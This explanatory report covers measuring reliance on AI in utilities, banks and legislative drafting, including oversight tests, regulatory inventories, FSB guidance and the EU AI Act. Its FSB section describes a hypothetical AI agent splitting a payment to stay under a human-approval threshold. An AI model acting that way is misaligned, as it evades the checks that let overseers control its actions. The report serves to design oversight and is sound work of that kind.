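People could check the predictions of the arguments for a gradual loss of control over the coming years, although some of the changes would be slow. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. The table lists other observations that would help show which side is right.

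| What to observe | Result that would support the gradual arguments | Result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | It falls as AI spreads, and governments pay less attention to voters | It holds steady, or falls without any loss of political influence |
| Recovery from similar storms, market crashes and software failures | It takes longer each time | It takes no longer than before |
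| Attempts to remove an AI system or slow it down | Organisations give up because they can't manage without it | Organisations succeed at a bearable cost |
| Public opposition to harmful uses | It comes after the uses have become hard to reverse | It changes plans early |

The most direct evidence may be whether operators still overrule AI, and whether they are right when they do. The existing cases are mixed. Brazil's grid operator overrode its planning program late but still prevented some of the harm, while doctors at the American hospital hardly corrected the biased health-risk score. Neither case involved a recent AI system.

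A fall in the number of recommendations that operators overrule would not show whether they were losing control, because the model might also be making fewer errors. Suppose a control room receives 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 100 are wrong. The operators overrule 80 recommendations and are right to do so in 60 cases. Five years later, the model makes only 50 errors a year.

| Five years later | Recommendations overruled | Operators right | Share of the model's errors caught |
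|---|---|---|---|
| Operators still check carefully | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| Operators have mostly stopped checking | 4 | 3 | 6% |
| Operators check but can no longer judge | 40 | 2 | 4% |

In the first case, the operators overrule the model half as often only because it makes half as many errors, so human control is intact. In the second, they are right just as often when they object, so a record of refusals alone would look reassuring, but they let nearly all the errors through. In the third, 38 of their 40 refusals did harm, which would give managers a good reason to stop letting operators overrule the model. This case would also be the clearest sign of the danger Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because the people who were supposed to take over if the model failed would no longer know how.

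## Ways to measure reliance and to find biased recommendations

An organisation can't test whether its staff still catch an AI system's errors unless it knows where they use AI. Regulators often know even less. In September 2026 New York became one of the first American states to ask its utilities where they use it.

### The New York inventory

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* adds that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs. The first reports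 were due around 16 November, but there seems to be no public account yet of what they contain.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This definition is broad enough to cover a neural-network demand forecaster from the 1990s, so the inventories should include old tools that staff no longer think of as AI.

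The commission worries about false output, bias, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", as well as what Utility Dive's headline calls "growing dependency". A list of AI uses doesn't measure dependence, because it may not show what would happen if each tool failed. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data when managing vegetation, and other utilities in the state use it to predict outages. The authority could probably postpone some tree-cutting if the drone software failed for a week, but a utility whose outage model failed the day before a storm might send its repair crews to the wrong towns.

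A regulator could learn much more by adding four questions for each system:

- How much of the normal workload could staff complete on time without it?
- What method would they use, and when did they last use it?
- Which other programs use its output?
- How often do staff reject its recommendations, and how often are they right to?

For the invented team that reviews 500 cases a day with AI and 100 by hand, the answer to the first question is 20%.

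On 13 October Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. Their petition would make utilities report each AI system's objectives and level of human oversight, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*. The petition also covers storm response, forecasts of energy and water demand, and outside suppliers. The regulator does not seem to have decided on it yet.

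The petition's evidence of harm is weak. Tong and Coleman cite recent California wildfires that were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast, and reports that conventional weather models predicted a February snowstorm better than AI models did. They don't know whether any utility in the northeast used AI forecasts for that storm. A few wrong forecasts can't show whether a model is biased, and the petition gives no conventional forecast of the fires to compare with the AI one. Still, the regulator couldn't find out whether the models are biased without the information the petition requests.

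After technology outages disrupted air travel, banking and email across the country, two Connecticut state senators called on utilities to testify in 2027 about how they would respond to such a failure, according to WSHU's *CT legislators want assurances utility companies are prepared for service outages* (2026). The testimony could help gauge utilities' dependence on AI, although the hearing isn't specifically about it. A utility that can explain how it would work without its computers has probably also thought about working without AI.

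### What each measure can find

Once an organisation has an inventory, it can concentrate on the systems whose failure or bias would do the most harm. The measures below find different problems.

| Measure | What it can detect | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the old method in parallel | Differences between the methods, and how good the fallback is | Maintaining the old method | Errors that both methods share |
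| Deciding a random share of cases without AI | Whether AI changes people's decisions | Slower work on those cases | Which decision was right |
| Drills in manual operation | Lost skills, outdated instructions, forgotten links between programs | Staff time | Small drops in quality |
| Fixed model versions, retested after each update | New errors in a new version | Building a set of past cases with known answers | Errors in cases unlike those in the set |
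| A second supplier | Errors that only one system makes | Another contract, and time spent on disagreements | Errors that both systems make |
| Pooled error reports | Small biases common to many users | Agreeing on definitions and sharing data | Biases that cancel out between users |
| Logs of rejected recommendations | Changes in how staff respond to the system | Very little | Whether the rejections were right |

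**Parallel methods.** Old forecasting software costs little to keep running, and comparing its forecasts with the new software's for the same hours can reveal a difference quickly. Suppose each forecast has random errors of 3%, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both programs use the same weather forecast. Subtracting one forecast from the other then removes most of the noise, leaving 3 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 1.3%. By the formula for detecting a small bias, it would take 57 independent hours to detect that one forecast runs 0.5% lower than the other, compared with 282 to detect a 0.5% bias in one forecast by checking it against actual demand. But if the weather forecast is biased, both programs will make the same mistake and comparing them won't reveal it, so the utility needs both tests.

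The parallel forecast also helps measure dependence. If the old method has random errors of 4% and the grid operator keeps enough reserve to cover three times the typical error, returning to the old method would raise the reserve from 9% of demand to 12%. On a 100,000 MW grid, that is 3,000 MW of extra capacity. An operator that can find this capacity at short notice depends on the new forecast much less than one that can't.

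**Cases without AI.** When people carry out the old method, running it in parallel cancels part of the labor saved by AI. For the hypothetical review team, a case takes five times as long without AI as with it. If the team handles 5% of its cases without AI, its total work rises by 20%, and if it handles 1% that way, by 4%.

Measuring reliance takes longer when reviewers handle a smaller share of requests without the AI's assessment. Suppose they approve 90% of requests when they work alone and 92% when they see the assessment. The team would need about 1,760 unaided cases to have a good chance of noticing this difference. That takes 71 working days at 25 cases a day (5% of requests) and well over a year at five a day (1%). A computer should choose the cases at random, because busy reviewers would tend to pick easy ones.

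A difference of two percentage points would show that the AI influences decisions, but not whether it improves them. Experienced staff would have to judge that by examining some of the cases without knowing how the first reviewer had worked. The test also can't show how well people worked before they had the tool, a limitation that Budzyń and colleagues also saw in colonoscopy trials.

A drill measures how much work staff can do by hand, without the AI tool, and finds practical problems that nobody would think to put in a report, such as a checklist that refers to a retired program. Operators should practise on a simulator and also switch the tool off in a test copy of their computer systems to see what else stops working.

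A short drill gives little evidence about the quality of reviewers' work. If reviewers miss 2% of serious errors when their skills are in practice and 4% after years of disuse, they would be expected to miss one error in a 50-error drill in the first case and two in the second. Staff may also prepare for a drill they know about. An unannounced drill is more realistic, but running one during a heatwave could cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

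**Retesting after updates.** An organisation that controls when it updates can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and study the cases where their answers differ. This matters even when the new version makes fewer errors, because those errors may be of a kind that staff aren't used to looking for.

When a system makes no serious errors in N test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/N (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For 500 test cases that is 0.6%, or up to about three serious errors a day for a team that handles 500 cases a day. The supplier must not train on the test cases, because a new version could then do well by having seen the answers.

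The Financial Stability Board warns that an AI agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An organisation should therefore retest an agent after connecting it to a new database, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

**A second supplier.** Suppose two models from different suppliers each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would be right in 95% of the cases the first got wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different suppliers. At that correlation, the second would be right in only about 55% of those cases. At 500 cases a day, the first model would make 25 errors. Staff who checked every case in which only one model was wrong would look at about 28 cases and find 14 of the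 25. That could be worth the effort, but about 11 of the first model's errors would remain among the other 472 cases.

**Pooled reports.** Organisations that pool their average errors to find a shared bias should also report the model version. Reports of serious incidents alone don't help much, because they leave out small errors and the number of ordinary cases is unknown. New York's twice-yearly reports could give the average error and version of each forecasting tool. The commission could then combine the results of utilities that use the same supplier.

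A log of rejected recommendations is more useful if it also records what people did instead. If operators changed a demand forecast 100 times last year and raised it in 65 of those cases, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the forecast tends to be too low, or the operators raise it as a precaution because a shortage does more harm than a surplus. They could find out which by comparing the original forecasts with metered demand.

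An organisation can test how often operators catch errors by inserting wrong recommendations into a simulator. If it inserts 100 over a year and the operators reject 60, the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Operators may be more suspicious in a simulator than on an ordinary night shift, but planting errors in a live control room would be reckless unless another program reliably blocked them before they took effect.

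### A one-year test for a demand forecast

Suppose a grid operator wants to know whether its day-ahead demand forecast is biased and whether it could manage without the forecast. Errors in neighbouring hours are strongly correlated, so the test for bias uses average errors for whole weeks. With random hourly errors of 3% and the correlation of 0.9 used in the earlier example, a weekly average typically varies by about 1 percentage point.

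1. The operator saves every forecast before anyone edits it, along with the model version and the weather forecast that went into it. It saves the edited forecast separately.
2. It decides before the test starts how far, if at all, it wants the forecast to run high, and measures bias from that target.
3. It chooses five checks in advance: the overall average, weekdays, weekends, the coldest days and the hottest days. Each has a 1% false-alarm rate, which limits the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.
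4. After a year, it runs the checks on the unedited forecasts and then on the edited ones, to see whether staff corrected any bias or added one.
5. Once a month, on a day chosen at random, planners use the fallback forecast to prepare a practice schedule by the usual deadline. They record whether they finished in time and how much extra reserve the schedule needed.

A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need 32 weeks to have a good chance of finding an overall bias of 0.5%. The stricter 1% rate raises this to 47 weeks, still within the year. The checks on extreme days are much less sensitive because the coldest 5% of days amount to only 18 a year. If the average error varies by 2 percentage points from one of these days to the next, the test will usually find a bias only if it exceeds 1.6%. A bias is most dangerous on these days, so the operator should keep adding to the record for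 several winters.

If the supplier updates the model in June, the operator can run the new version on the saved inputs from the whole previous year instead of starting again with a few weeks of data. This works only if the new version was not trained on that year's demand.

Most of the work is storing data and running a short program. The main expense is the planners' time, perhaps 12 days a year. The test can't find a bias that appears only in conditions that didn't occur that year, and a practice schedule doesn't put planners under the pressure of a real emergency.

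### Missing decisions as a test for legislative drafting

A legislative drafting office can test its reliance on AI by removing decisions from policy instructions and seeing whether anyone notices that they are missing. The removed decisions give the office something close to a right answer, which it otherwise lacks because it can't check a draft the way a grid operator checks a forecast against metered demand.

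The office could begin by testing the model alone. Officials would write 200 instructions for different regulations, because repeating one instruction would show only what the model does with that regulation. Each instruction would leave out a threshold, such as the size of town or company the rule should cover, and officials would agree on a sensible middle value for it before seeing any output. The model would then draft all 200 regulations. If it has no general tendency, its thresholds should make the rules narrower than the officials' values would about as often as broader. The test would probably catch a model that chose the narrower rule 60% of the time, because the formula requires 196 cases to detect a tendency of that size.

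The officials' values are opinions, so this part of the test measures how far the model departs from the office's judgement. It costs little, and the office can repeat it with every new version of the model.

The second part tests the drafters. The office prepares 20 realistic instructions and removes two important decisions from each. Two drafters work on each instruction, one randomly assigned to use the model and the other to work without it. The office then counts how many of the 40 missing decisions each group refers back to the policy staff. The correct number is 40, because drafters should ask about every missing decision.

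If the unaided drafters ask about 28 of the 40 and those with the model ask about 16, the model is probably filling gaps that a minister should fill. A test of this size can reliably detect a difference of roughly this size or larger, and the office should use more instructions if the same few people write most of the drafts. At one day per draft, the exercise takes drafters 40 working days in total.

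Drafters who know they are being tested may look harder for gaps than usual, so the office could mix a few of the test instructions into ordinary work and stop the resulting drafts before they reach a minister. Neither part of the test would detect slanted wording in a clause whose numbers are all correct. A blind comparison by lawyers for the affected groups might detect some of it, but their opinions would differ too.

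### Evidence that the measures work

The best evidence comes from checks against outcomes, such as the one that led the manufacturer of the American health-risk score to correct most of the score's bias. But a bias can persist after it is found. NESO's control room still skips many batteries despite the monthly figures, and Germany's demand forecasts stayed too low for years.

There is less evidence about tests of dependence. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial measured doctors' work after they lost their AI software, but no equivalent seems to have been published for a control room, trading floor or drafting office. An operator that does badly in such a test has little reason to publish the results, so a regulator might have to require operators to report them in confidence.

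### Voluntary guidance for industrial sites and banks

In their guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail. This voluntary advice fits the measures above well, especially drills and fallbacks, but each operator decides how often to test and what result is good enough.

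Banks received similar advice from the Financial Stability Board, which published a draft set of 12 "sound practices" in June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. The practices are not an international standard, but supervisors may come to use them as a yardstick, according to the law firm Linklaters. Four deal with the organisation as a whole, including the responsibilities of its board and a process for identifying and documenting AI. The other eight follow a system from selection to daily use. Several bear directly on reliance:

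- Institutions test and monitor each use in proportion to its importance and risk.
- They match human oversight to a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, as well as its risk.
- They include AI-related technology failures and cyberattacks in their exercises.
- They plan for the loss of an outside supplier and watch for concentration further down the supply chain.

The Board published the final version on 15 October and strengthened the advice on AI agents. It now advises institutions to set clear, risk-based conditions for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report. The Board also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It instead warns firms that agents don't think as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected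 ways, according to UA.News' *FSB strengthens recommendations on oversight of agentic AI*.

A rule requiring human approval works only if it catches the right cases and leaves people time to judge them. Suppose a bank requires approval for payments above €10,000. An agent told to finish payments quickly might split a €19,800 payment into two of €9,900. If the bank lowers the limit and 300 payments a day reach one employee, that person has 90 seconds for each and may approve them without really checking. A low limit can therefore give less protection than a high one. The bank could keep the high limit and review a small random sample of the payments below it, which could also reveal small, repeated errors that no risk-based rule would flag.

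The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) broadly agreed with the draft's account of AI's benefits and risks, but asked regulators not to turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. This is reasonable for testing methods, because a bank's fraud detector and its email assistant need very different checks, but it is less convincing for basic records. If every bank recorded errors in its own way, regulators couldn't pool the data. The law firm Skadden, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), already advises institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI.

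### The EU's rules on safety components

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding, but a 2026 amendment postponed its main duties for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. These duties cover AI systems that their makers intend as "safety components" in running important digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifies that overseers should be able to stay aware of automation bias.

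The meaning of "safety component" determines how much of this applies to advisory tools. While the law was still a draft, Bertuzzi reported in *The AI Act's Fine Line On Critical Infrastructure* (2023) that the member states wanted to separate safety components from the management system. In a dam, the mechanism that releases water would belong to the management system, while the technology that monitors water pressure would be a safety component. The introductory text of the adopted Act similarly describes safety components as systems that directly protect people, property or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.

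A tool can therefore be a safety component even if it only gives advice. Software that warns staff of dangerous pressure in a gas pipe would probably qualify. A day-ahead demand forecast probably would not, because its purpose is to help run the grid, but a bias in it could still use up the reserve on a cold evening. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision or do a narrow procedural task, if they pose no significant risk. A supplier of a tool like CAISO's outage reviewer might try to use this exemption.

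Infrastructure companies had argued for a narrow definition. A telecoms representative told Bertuzzi that the danger was "highly hypothetical" and reported knowing of no outage caused by a wrong forecast of network traffic. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties answered by citing India's huge blackout of 2012, which he attributed to a miscalculation of peak demand. His example concerns forecasting errors in general, not AI, but it is a good reason to doubt that only protective equipment needs careful testing. The companies also had a fair point that strict rules could discourage tools that find cracks or worn parts before they become dangerous. The member states excluded cybersecurity software from the definition so that operators could keep using ordinary anti-virus programs.

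Even for systems that do qualify, records may not be kept long enough to reveal a small bias. The Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, or about 26 weeks, but the simplest version of the forecast test needs 32 weeks of data.

The Act's list of high-risk uses omits trading software and legislative drafting, although it includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that helps judges research and interpret the law. An AI tool that helps a court interpret a statute could therefore face stricter rules than the tool that drafted the statute.
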